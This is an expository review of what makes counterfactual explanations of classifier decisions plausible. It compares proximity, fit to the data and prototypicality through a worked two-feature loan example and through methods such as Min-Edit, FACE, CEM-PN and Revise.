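# What makes a counterfactual explanation plausible: proximity, representativeness and prototypicality

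## Counterfactual explanations and three meanings of plausible

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a computer model would have had to differ for the model to give another answer. The usual example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) describe an automated system that turns down a request for $5,000 over two years. The applicant asks why and is told that the system would have approved $4,500 over one year. By comparing the two applications, the applicant can work out what mattered and perhaps what to try next, although the answer doesn't describe the system's inner workings.

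The loan system is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". It receives each application as a list of features. For example, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) trained a loan classifier in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* on four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the amount and the term. The refused application is the query, the input whose classification needs explaining. The $4,500 application is the counterfactual. A counterfactual can be a changed version of the query, as here, or a different real case, so long as the classifier puts it in another class, called the target class. With two classes, there is only one possible target, but a classifier of handwritten digits has nine for each query. In symbols, with f for the classifier, x for the query and x′ for the counterfactual, f(x) =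 y and f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the target class and differs from y.

Every possible application can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Validity is whether the classifier assigns the counterfactual to the target class, which means the point has crossed the boundary. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that an applicant who acts on an invalid counterfactual may put in the effort and get the same refusal again. Sparsity is how few features differ between query and counterfactual. The loan example changes two, the amount and the term. Many researchers want sparse counterfactuals because short lists of changes seem easier to understand. Not everyone agrees, as Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) note in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, their review of research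 on how people can get unfavourable automated decisions reversed.

Validity alone rules out very little. A loan applicant who is told that the bank would have lent to someone earning ten billion dollars a year may well have received a valid counterfactual, but has learned nothing from it. With images, the change can instead be too small, since altering a few pixels can sometimes flip the class without anyone noticing the difference. Researchers therefore also require counterfactuals to be plausible, but they agree only on the rough meaning, which is that people would find the counterfactual realistic, comprehensible and suitable as an explanation.

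### Three readings

Delaney and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) grouped the literature's claims about plausibility under three ideas. A counterfactual is plausible in the proximity sense if it is close to the query, in the representativeness sense if it lies where real data lie, and in the prototypicality sense if it resembles a prototype of the target class (an instance or average that represents the class's central tendency).

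A close counterfactual has the advantage of keeping most of the applicant's situation as it is, a representative one of describing a case that could exist, and a prototypical one of clearly belonging to its class. A point that has only just crossed the boundary may not look much like either class. Delaney and colleagues wanted to separate the three so that they could measure counterfactuals drawn by people against each.

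Not everyone uses "plausible" to cover proximity, representativeness and prototypicality. Many technical authors use it only for fit to the data and treat closeness as a separate virtue. Karimi and colleagues first restrict the search to a plausible region of the input space, then look for the point in it closest to the query. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) also lists plausibility and similarity as separate properties. In such papers, proximity and plausibility are competing goals. In the work that Delaney and colleagues had in mind, which goes back to a method Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, counterfactuals count as plausible because they are close to the query.

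### A worked example

In this example, a classifier uses two features, x1 and x2, and accepts an applicant when x1 + x2 is at least 10. The query, (4,4), sums to 8, so the classifier rejects it. The data contain four other rejected cases, at (3,4), (4,3), (4,5) and (5,4), and five accepted cases, at (8,3), (9,3), (10,3), (9,2) and (9,4). Distances are straight-line distances.

For proximity, the best choice is (5,5), the closest accepted point to (4,4). It lies on the boundary, at a distance of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. If the counterfactual must be a case from the data, the nearest accepted one is (8,3), at √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. The mean of the accepted cases can serve as a prototype. Their x1 values are 8, 9, 10, 9 and 9, and their x2 values are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4, so the mean is (9,3), at √(5² + 1²) = 5.10.

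| Candidate | Grounds for choosing it | Distance to query | To nearest accepted case | To class average | To nearest refused case on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | closest accepted point | 1.41 | 3.61 | 4.47 | 1.00 |
| (8,3) | closest real accepted case | 4.12 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| (9,3) | average of the accepted class | 5.10 | 0 | 0 | 4.12 |

All three candidates are valid and change both features, so sparsity does not distinguish them. A counterfactual at (6,4) changes only one feature, but it lies 2 away from the query, so the sparsest counterfactual is not the closest. Among the three candidates, the closer one is to the query, the farther it is from the class average.

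How much the three readings differ depends on the data. In this example, the accepted cases form a cluster well back from the boundary. If they were clustered around (5,5) instead, all three approaches would produce nearly the same counterfactual. The average also happens to match a real case here, but in general it need not, and it may even describe an impossible one, such as a person with 1.4 children.

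### Two ways of fitting the data

The last column of the table shows a difficulty with representativeness. The point (5,5) is far from every accepted case, but it does not look isolated. It lies only 1 away from the refused cases at (4,5) and (5,4), the same distance that separates the accepted cases (8,3) and (9,3). Those two refused cases are its only neighbours on file within a radius of 1.5, and the real case (4,5) also has two.

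The point (5,5) lies where real data lie if data of any class count, but not if the data must come from the target class. The first standard is the pooled sense of representativeness and the second is the target-class sense, and both are in current use. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) counts a counterfactual as plausible if its feature values fall within the data distribution and do not make it an outlier. *CounterFlow* (2026) is stricter, requiring the density of the target class at the counterfactual to exceed some positive constant. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) also uses the target-class sense, so plausibility depends on whether the recommended case is realistic among favourable outcomes.

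The relation between the two is simple to write down. Let p(x) be the density of all data at a point x, P(y) the share of the data in class y, and p(x | y) the density within that class. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) p(x | y),

with the sum running over all classes. A large p(x) may come entirely from the wrong term. At (5,5) the refused class supplies all the nearby cases. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, reject pooled density as a sufficient test for this reason, since a dense region may belong to the class that the query is already in. They require a minimum density within the target class instead.

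They also have the practical worry that equally good classifiers can put the boundary in different places, because data are sparse between classes. A classifier that accepted at 10.5 instead of 10 would sort all nine cases on file as before, but it would refuse (5,5). It would still accept (8,3) and (9,3).

The target-class sense also has an unclear boundary, because whether a point qualifies depends on how much density one requires. If a counterfactual needs at least four of the five accepted cases within a radius of 1.5, counting any case at the point itself, (8,3) passes. If it needs all five, (8,3) fails and only points close to the prototype, (9,3), pass. Tan and colleagues describe the same effect in their method, where a higher threshold confines the search to the core of the class, so that the counterfactual is farther from the query or none can be reached. A strict enough density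 requirement therefore comes close to requiring prototypicality, at least when the class forms a single cluster. Researchers also group these approaches differently. Karimi and colleagues put real cases from the dataset and near-prototypes into one category, separate from methods that look for dense regions, while Delaney and colleagues discuss using real cases under representativeness.

Delaney and colleagues also use one term for both senses. They introduce representativeness as staying within the distribution, but one of their measures for it tests which class the counterfactual resembles more, by comparing how well a network trained on the target class and a network trained on the original class can rebuild it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar mixture in a review of methods that aim to stay close to the data manifold, the region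 of the input space where realistic instances lie. Some measured the distance to the nearest instance, some measured the density of the data along a path from query to counterfactual, and some relied on a compressed encoding of the training set. A claim that a method yields "representative" or "realistic" counterfactuals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data they were compared with, and how.

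### The right features

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) had earlier surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. They concluded that developers call a counterfactual plausible for four reasons: it is close to the query and the decision boundary, it uses the "right" features, it fits the data distribution, or it comes from the training data. Closeness is proximity. Fit to the distribution is representativeness, and taking a case straight from the training data is one way to achieve it. The list has no separate entry for prototypicality, and using the "right" features doesn't match any of the three meanings.

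In this literature, counterfactuals should mostly change features that a person can change, in ways that respect cause and effect. Karimi and colleagues distinguish a bank balance, which someone can act on directly, from a credit score, which changes only as a result of other things such as regular debt payments, and from a birthplace, which never changes. They give the case of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who cannot get a US visa to attend a conference. Many students from other countries with the same field and academic record may have received one, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is realistic but useless as advice. Conversely, a series of feasible steps can lead to a combination of features that rarely occurs in the data.

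In the worked example, let x2 stand for years of schooling, which cannot go down. The points (8,3) and (9,3) are then impossible for this applicant, however well they fit the accepted class, because each requires x2 to fall from 4 to 3. The real case (9,4) and the point (5,5) remain possible. To illustrate cause and effect, suppose instead that each unit added to x1 raises x2 by half a unit. The applicant can then reach the boundary at about (5.33, 4.67) by acting on x1 alone. A count of differing features would be two, even though the applicant acted on only one.

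Determining any of this requires knowledge of the person and of how the features influence one another, which the classifier and data points alone don't provide. Keane and colleagues proposed standard measures for several other properties but not for this one, because researchers would first have to agree, for each dataset, on which features can change and possibly on a causal model.

### How often researchers asked people

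On the original definition, a plausible counterfactual is one that people find realistic and comprehensible, so one would expect claims of plausibility to rest on tests with people. Mostly they have rested on intuition, backed by computed scores that only measure the property assumed to make a counterfactual plausible. Keane and colleagues noted that this is circular, since a method that generates counterfactuals within the distribution is called plausible because its counterfactuals are within the distribution. Using the table above to decide which candidate is most plausible would be circular too, since each candidate comes first, or ties for first, in the column that matches the grounds for choosing it.

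In their 2021 survey, Keane and colleagues found that 36 of 117 papers (31%) included a user study of any kind. Many of those studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all, which cannot show whether one kind of counterfactual is better than another. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, only 25 tested it on people, and only 7 compared one method with another in a user study. The survey also gives the 25 papers as 21%, apparently because 25 is 21% of 117. Delaney and colleagues cite the first figure as 36 out of 127, which would make 28% and looks like a slip. Their abstract says that about 7% of methods were "tested on users", but in the survey that figure counts only comparative tests.

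Those figures are now five years old, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relied on the 21% and the 7%. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a newer and much larger count, covering explainable AI as a whole, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They collected 18,254 papers and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms for human evaluation. Of those, 128 reported testing an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of all the papers collected.

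That percentage is probably too low. The search would have missed any paper whose title and abstract did not mention its user study, and Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated with users. They reply that even a tenfold error would bring their figure only to 7%. Neither count separates counterfactual explanations from the rest of the field, so the current share of counterfactual methods tested on people is unknown.

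## Proximity: closeness to the input

The idea that a good counterfactual is a close one came to computer science from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis asked what makes a sentence such as "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" true. He answered using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, ranked by their similarity to the actual world. Roughly, "if p were the case, q would be the case" is true when some world with both p and q is closer to ours than any world with p but without q. The kangaroo sentence is true if, in the worlds most like ours where kangaroos have no tails, they topple over.

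*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the phrase "closest possible world" to automated decisions, where it meant the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired outcome. Newer methods are usually compared with the paper's method, which Delaney and colleagues call Min-Edit.

### What Lewis's ordering was for

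Lewis used his similarity ordering to determine whether the "then" part of a counterfactual follows from a given "if" part. Wachter and colleagues instead start with the "then" part, such as an approved loan, and search for an "if" part. They can check whether the resulting sentence is true by running the classifier on the changed application, without using similarity. In the worked example, the classifier would have accepted both (5,5) and (9,3), so closeness only serves to choose which of these true counterfactuals to tell the applicant.

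Ordinary similarity caused trouble even for Lewis's own purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to say when particular counterfactuals are true attracted intense criticism. Kit Fine objected that ordinary similarity would make "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" false, because a world where the button failed would be much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. Avoiding big, widespread violations of the laws of nature came first, then matching actual history exactly over as large a region as possible, then avoiding small violations of law. Approximate similarity in particular facts came last and counted for little or nothing.

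A distance between feature values mostly measures that last kind of similarity. By this measure, £44,000 is nearly the same income as £45,000, and a pixel one shade darker is nearly the same pixel. The distance also doesn't depend on laws. If a higher income would bring larger savings, the closest world in Lewis's sense contains both changes, but the larger savings add to the feature distance. So Lewis's theory can't justify a pixel or feature distance, which needs a separate justification.

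Wachter and colleagues noted that philosophers had never agreed on how to measure distance between possible worlds, and left the question for later work. They acknowledged treating features as independent, but argued that counterfactuals can be useful without an accurate causal model, which is hard to build. They also thought that several different close worlds might often help a person more than the single closest one.

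### From real neighbours to synthetic ones

An older way to find a close counterfactual is to retrieve the query's nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar stored case from another class. In the worked example, this is (8,3). Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, trace the idea to work from 1994. The idea belongs to case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by consulting stored ones, although few researchers there had seriously used unlike neighbours as explanations.

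*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates proximity with an app that predicts whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. An 80 kg man has had six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A good counterfactual is an otherwise identical man who drank over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A bad one is a woman who had 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal, because she differs from him in four ways and he can't tell which of them mattered.

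Good neighbours of this kind seem to be rare. Keane and Smyth paired cases from different classes in 20 standard datasets and counted the features on which they differed. In 19 of the 20, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal made little difference. Keane and Smyth suggest that this scarcity may explain why most researchers turned to synthetic counterfactuals, which a program constructs by altering the query.

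The count probably overstates the problem, since it covers pairs and a query needs only one good neighbour. In the drink-drive data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs were good, which would give each of the 9,291 cases about 60 good counterfactuals if they were evenly spread, though they may well not be. Still, a method that depends on stored cases can't provide a suitable counterfactual for a person who resembles nobody in the other class. A synthetic method can always try to generate one, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the resulting case may be impossible.

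*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactuals for data recorded over time, describes several methods that still copy part of a real neighbour into the query. It says practitioners find the results easier to trust, but warns of a bias towards common patterns.

### The Min-Edit loss

Min-Edit constructs its counterfactual by minimising a loss, a number that is lower for better candidates:

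L(x′, λ) = λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f returns a score, such as the probability of approval, instead of a class, and y′ is the target score. The first term is the squared gap between the candidate's score and the target, weighted by λ, and the second is the candidate's distance from the query. If the target is 0.5 and a candidate scores 0.4, the squared gap is 0.01, which adds 0.1 to the loss when λ is 10 and 10 when λ is 1,000. When λ is small, the candidate with the lowest loss may be close to the query but miss the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

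Squaring the gap penalises overshooting as well as falling short, so a target of 0.5 keeps the counterfactual near the boundary. In a test on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, and the three counterfactuals they print all score 0.51. Some later papers, including one by Delaney and colleagues, multiply the distance by λ instead. Raising λ then moves the counterfactual closer to the query, the opposite of its effect in the original formula.

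For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k. Adding up absolute changes gives the L1 or Manhattan distance. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k: take how far each case lies from the feature's median, then take the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper on a feature that varies a lot. (If more than half of the cases share one value, the deviation is zero and the formula breaks down, so many yes-or-no features need separate treatment.)

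The choice of distance can change which features a counterfactual alters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for counterfactuals that would give each student an average prediction. The network predicted above-average grades for one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With an unscaled squared L2 distance, the counterfactual was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an extreme change in grade average added little to the distance. With the weighted L1 distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

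The worked example, with its query at (4,4), shows the same thing with less arithmetic. Every boundary point from (4,6) to (6,4) adds a total of 2 to the query's features, so all are at an L1 distance of 2. L2 distance is smallest at (5,5), which splits the change evenly. Over the nine cases on file, the median absolute deviation is 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Dividing each feature's change by its deviation makes the L1 distance smallest at (6,4), which changes only x1.

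| Candidate | L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (6,4) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (4,6) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (8,3) | 4.12 | 5 | 3 |

The closest accepted point is now (6,4), which changes one feature. Researchers say that L1 encourages sparsity because it can make a single-feature change the closest one, whereas L2 tends to spread the change across features. Because of the weighting, the spread of the data also affects which points count as near, so Min-Edit depends on the data as well as the query and the boundary.

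### Closeness as a ranking

Later work has mostly left the choice of distance function open. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine formal properties that an explanation method might have and prove which methods satisfy which combinations. They find two main notions of closeness in existing methods. Some methods minimise the features changed, and others minimise a distance d. A method of the second kind returns a set of new feature values if putting them into the query changes its class and no other class-changing set gives a smaller d.

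Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for any d, such a method only ranks what they call credulous sufficient reasons and returns the top of the list. A credulous sufficient reason is a set of new values that changes the class of this particular query when its other values stay the same. In their example, a classifier recommends an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. Changing "reading" to "skiing" changes the recommendation to the mountains, so "skiing" is a credulous reason. It is only a credulous reason because on a mild day the classifier recommends the cinema even if the friend likes skiing. "Hot" is a stronger, sceptical reason because the classifier never recommends the cinema on a hot day.

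The proof does not favour one distance over another. The ranking need not measure closeness to the query at all, since a rule that put the most typical members of the target class first would fit the same general scheme. The formal work therefore defines proximity precisely but gives no reason to prefer it. Like many technical authors, Amgoud and Cooper treat plausibility as separate from similarity.

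They also describe a looser version, which they call Lewisian, that accepts any counterfactual within a fixed distance τ. In the worked example, setting τ = 1 under L2 would leave the applicant with no counterfactual, because the nearest accepted point is 1.41 away. The label is imprecise, since Lewis's account has no fixed limit.

Finding the closest counterfactual can also be hard. Amgoud and Cooper show that the problem is NP-hard even for classifiers written as logical formulas, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time polynomial in the number of features. Min-Edit searches by gradual improvement and can get stuck in a local optimum. Wachter and colleagues restart it from several random points and keep the best result, which is close but not guaranteed to be the closest.

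### The case for closeness

The usual argument for close counterfactuals is that they are sparse. Many researchers defend sparsity by citing the limits of working memory. Keane and Smyth prefer to cite category learning, where people learning unfamiliar categories do better with examples that differ in one feature. But the table shows that closeness leads to sparsity only under some distance measures.

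Relevance is a better argument for proximity. A classifier may accept millions of possible applications, and Keane and Smyth note that nobody wants a separate counterfactual for every extra $10 of salary. Choosing the smallest sufficient change narrows these to one and leaves out whatever the person didn't need to change. More distant counterfactuals can mislead people about what they needed to change. In the worked example, (9,3) lowers x2 from 4 to 3, although a higher x2 improves an application. An applicant who compared (4,4) with (9,3) might conclude that x2 had counted against them, an impression that (5,5) doesn't give.

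A close counterfactual also gives information about the boundary. From (5,5), the applicant can see that the application fell short by 2 in total, whereas (9,3) shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between the application and that point. Whether people learn more from close counterfactuals has to be tested in experiments.

### Changes nobody can see

These arguments suit a loan form with four features much better than a photograph. In image recognition, the smallest change that alters the class is called an adversarial perturbation, and researchers study it as a way to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that it is "a counterfactual by a different name".

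When an input has many features, the nearest counterfactual can be a change that nobody would notice. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.01 is invisible. The L1 distance is 7.84 and the L2 distance is 0.28. Turning ten pixels from black to white, enough to add a short stroke, gives an L1 distance of 10 and an L2 distance of 3.16. If both changes alter the class, the invisible one is nearer by either measure. It may well alter the class, because in a classifier that adds up weighted pixels, with weights of similar size, 784 changes of 0.01 in the right directions move the score about as far as turning eight pixels from black to white. The more pixels there are, the smaller each change can be for the same effect.

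A counterfactual like this is valid and describes the classifier's behavior accurately. It may be useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses. But to someone who asks why the system read a 4 as a 9, the counterfactual will look the same as the original image.

In signals recorded over time, a change can be visible and still make no sense. Keane and colleagues show two counterfactuals for what they call an EEG, a recording of brain activity. One is a real neighbour at an L1 distance of 38.29. The other, made with Min-Edit, is about ten times closer, at 3.88, but it has a sudden spike, and an outlier detector places it outside the data. The real neighbour fits the data but is too far away to help much. Keane and colleagues judge that neither is likely to be plausible to users, though this is their opinion of one example rather than a result from users. The example comes from an earlier version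 of *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020). The later version uses heart recordings (ECGs) and no EEGs, so "EEG" may be a slip.

The spikes also appeared in other signals. Delaney, Greene and Keane compared Min-Edit on five datasets with their own method, which copies a stretch of the nearest unlike neighbour into the query and lengthens it until the class changes. Min-Edit's counterfactuals were closer to the query than real neighbours were by L1 and L2 distance, but farther away by the largest change at any single moment. On the heart recordings, one detector flagged 50% of Min-Edit's counterfactuals as outside the data, compared with 16% for the other method. With another detector, the rates were almost the same (28% and 26%).

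Delaney, Greene and Keane conclude that proximity is a poor guide to plausibility. They measured plausibility with outlier detectors, so their finding is that a counterfactual can be close to the input but fit the data poorly. The search may also have caused some of the spikes, because they ran Min-Edit with an optimiser that tends to perform poorly when it has many variables to adjust.

### Measuring distance in a better space

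Defenders of proximity can reply that the problem is the choice of distance measure. Wachter and colleagues argued this in 2017, saying that work on adversarial perturbations tends to use distances that favour small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The L1 distance does favour changing fewer variables. But Min-Edit uses L1, and Delaney and colleagues still count among its risks that it can produce images that look no different from the query.

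Keane and colleagues call for a distance measure that matches how similar things seem to people. They report that no user study had shown which measure does this, or how close a counterfactual has to be. For loan forms and heart signals, such a measure might help a good deal, since a person would see a spike as a large change. For images it would make the objection worse, because a change nobody can see has a perceived distance of almost zero and would therefore be the nearest counterfactual.

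Images need a distance measure that treats invisible noise as a large change and a redrawn stroke as a small one, and building one requires knowledge of what real images look like. Another approach is to search a latent space, the compressed code in which a network represents images. Delaney and colleagues describe a method called Revise, which alters the code until the class changes and uses a network trained on real images to turn the code back into a picture. Revise still measures distance in pixels. If it avoids invisible noise, that is because the network mostly can't produce such noise. The result may also look unlike the query, since the network regenerates the whole picture.

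On this reply, closeness is still a way of choosing between candidates, but it doesn't make them plausible. Wachter and colleagues had already largely accepted this view. They wrote that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close, and that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could describe the space of real images.

*P2CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) presents a method for loan-style data that handles fit to the data and proximity in separate steps. An outlier detector first rules out candidates that don't fit the data. The method then compares the rest on three distances: the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. It keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. On those distances alone, both (5,5) and (6,4) would survive in the worked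 example, because (5,5) has the smaller largest change and (6,4) changes fewer features.

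## Representativeness: fit to the data

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The class it assigns to such an input may be an accident of training, and a search for the nearest counterfactual can return one of these inputs. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, argued that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to a physician, if not dangerous. They set out to measure the risk of generating such unsupported explanations.

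### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that doesn't cross the decision boundary connects it to a training case that the classifier correctly puts in the target class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of the target class that contains no such case. Nobody can check every point on a path, so in practice Laugel and colleagues accept a chain of points that all fall in the target class, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

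Their first test looked for unjustified regions near each query. They drew a ball around the query that extended to the nearest correctly classified training case of another class, and filled it with random points. They kept the points that the classifier put in the other class, and grouped those that lay within ε of each other. Groups that contained or touched a real case counted as justified. For the remaining groups, they widened the search layer by layer to see whether any connected to a real case farther out.

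On five combinations of dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of queries had at least one unjustified point nearby. These figures make the danger look larger than it is, since one stray point is enough to count. The average share of nearby counterfactual points that were unjustified was 26.6% on data about criminal reoffending, and between 6% and 16% on three of the other combinations. (The remaining figure, 0.05% for a dataset of iris flowers, is probably a misprint. The second test used iris queries with a share of at least 25%, which that average and its small spread would rule out.)

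The second test ran three published methods only on risky queries, those where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. Between 0% and 37% of the resulting counterfactuals were unjustified, with a range of 2% to 6% on the reoffending data. Delaney and colleagues cite this work as showing that 30% of explanations could be out-of-distribution in some domains. This reading is loose because the test measured connection to real cases, and only for risky queries.

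Connection is also a weak requirement. In the worked example, where the classifier accepts an applicant when x1 + x2 is at least 10, the accepted points form one connected region, so all of them are justified, including (5,5), which is 3.61 from the nearest accepted case. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, whose boundary is also straight, can't produce an unjustified counterfactual. They add that, in early experiments, adversarial perturbations also seemed to meet their definition of justified.

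The workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) treats distance from the data as a separate matter. Its measure divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of the target class by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For (5,5) this gives 3.61 / 1 = 3.61, so the point is more than three times as isolated as its nearest real case. The measure is confusingly called "proximity", although it concerns closeness to the data and not to the query.

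### Ways to enforce fit

Laugel and colleagues advise using training cases as counterfactuals until something better is available. A correctly classified case of the target class justifies itself, so this ensures fit to the target class, but only minimally, because a real case can still be an outlier. If the method selects cases by the classifier's label instead of the true one, the case may actually belong to the other class. As with any nearest unlike neighbour, there may also be no suitable case near the query.

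Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, drop the restriction to real cases and require a minimum density instead. Their δ-plausible counterfactual for a query x and a target class y′ is

x′ = argmin d(x, z) over all z with f(z) = y′ and p(z, y′) ≥ δ

In words, it is the point closest to the query among those that the classifier puts in the target class and where the density of that class is at least δ. This is the target-class sense of representativeness. The density is the joint density p(z, y′) = P(y′) p(z | y′), so a fixed δ is harder to reach in a rare class.

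To find such points quickly, Artelt and Hammer model each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. A point is then dense enough roughly when it lies inside one of several ellipses (ellipsoids, with more features). For simple classifiers such as linear models and decision trees, a solver can find the closest valid point in each ellipse, and the method keeps the closest of these. In the worked example, suppose the accepted class is dense enough within a distance of 1 from its average, (9,3). The δ-plausible counterfactual for (4,4) is then about (8.02, 3.20), at a distance of 4.10. In their experiments, Artelt and Hammer set δ to the median density of the training cases in the target class. This threshold is strict because about half of the real cases in the class fall below it.

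A realistic case may still be out of reach for a particular person. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who learns that they should double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. FACE therefore looks at what lies between the query and the counterfactual. It treats training cases as points in a network and links any two that are close enough. The link between cases i and j costs

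−log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

which is the length of the step multiplied by a penalty for low density at its midpoint. At a density of 0.1 the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route from the query to a training case that the classifier puts in the target class with enough confidence, and where the density exceeds a threshold.

FACE pools all the data in both its uses of density, so it doesn't check that the endpoint lies among members of the target class. Its network can also be disconnected. In the worked example, the closest refused and accepted cases are (5,4) and (8,3), which are 3.16 apart. If FACE links only cases less than 3 apart, it finds no counterfactual. If it allows links of up to 3.2, it reaches (8,3) through (5,4), taking one small step and then one long jump across empty space. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting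 with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears. Even a path without jumps joins the records of different people, so it doesn't show that anyone has moved along it.

With images, density is hard to estimate, and researchers tend to use neural networks instead. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error suggests that an input is unlike the training data. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, built this into a method that Delaney and colleagues call CEM-PN. The letters PN stand for "pertinent negative", something whose absence keeps the query in its class. In one of their examples, a handwritten 3 lacks a short horizontal line at the top that would make it a 5. CEM-PN looks for an addition v to the query x that minimises

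c · g(x + v) + β‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂² + γ‖x + v − AE(x + v)‖₂²

Here g is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, with a floor so that the search doesn't keep lowering it once the class has clearly changed. The next two terms keep the addition sparse and small. The last term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the changed image and the autoencoder's version of it.

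That last term does not depend on class. A picture that still looks like a good 3 satisfies it as well as a good 5 does, so CEM-PN only encourages fit to the data as a whole, through a penalty that the other terms can outweigh. Artelt and Hammer object that a related method with the same penalty does not guarantee a plausible result, or even a valid one. A working autoencoder also needs plenty of data. Dhurandhar and colleagues used one for handwritten digits but left it out for brain scans, where they had too few examples.

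Revise, the latent-space method, comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They state its aim as the closest point in the target class with p(x) > γ, where p is the density of all the data. But Revise never computes p. Instead, it adjusts the query's latent code z to reduce

ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ d(x, G(z))

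The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the target, and G is the network that decodes z. The method relies on G to produce only realistic inputs.

G can fail at this even on a short table of numbers. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, Revise recommends changes for a client who is likely to default on a credit card. The client's most recent bill should be about 2,060 and their highest bill over the last six months about 1,549, which is impossible if the most recent bill falls within those months. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction. Revise may also fail to find any counterfactual, and Delaney and colleagues cite a failure rate of 22% on handwritten digits.

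FACE, CEM-PN and Revise thus all use the classifier to check a point's class and the pooled data to check its fit. A point can pass both checks while its only real neighbours belong to the original class, as (5,5) does. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) say in *CounterFlowNet* that a counterfactual should lie on the data manifold of the target class, but the outlier score they use also pools the classes, comparing the counterfactual with its neighbours in the whole training set.

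### When the classifier drops out

Requiring density in the target class solves that problem, but Artelt and Hammer prove that the δ-plausible counterfactual then doesn't depend on the classifier, provided the classifier never makes a mistake.

The proof is short. A classifier can be perfect only if the classes don't overlap, meaning that no point has positive density in two classes. Any point with positive density in the target class then belongs to that class alone, and a perfect classifier must put it there. Every point with a density of at least δ has positive density, so the classifier puts all of them in the target class. The condition f(z) = y′ therefore excludes nothing, and one can delete it. What remains is the search for the closest point to the query where the target class is dense enough, and the classifier plays no part in that. (Strictly, a classifier with an expected error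 of zero could still be wrong at isolated points, which the proof ignores.)

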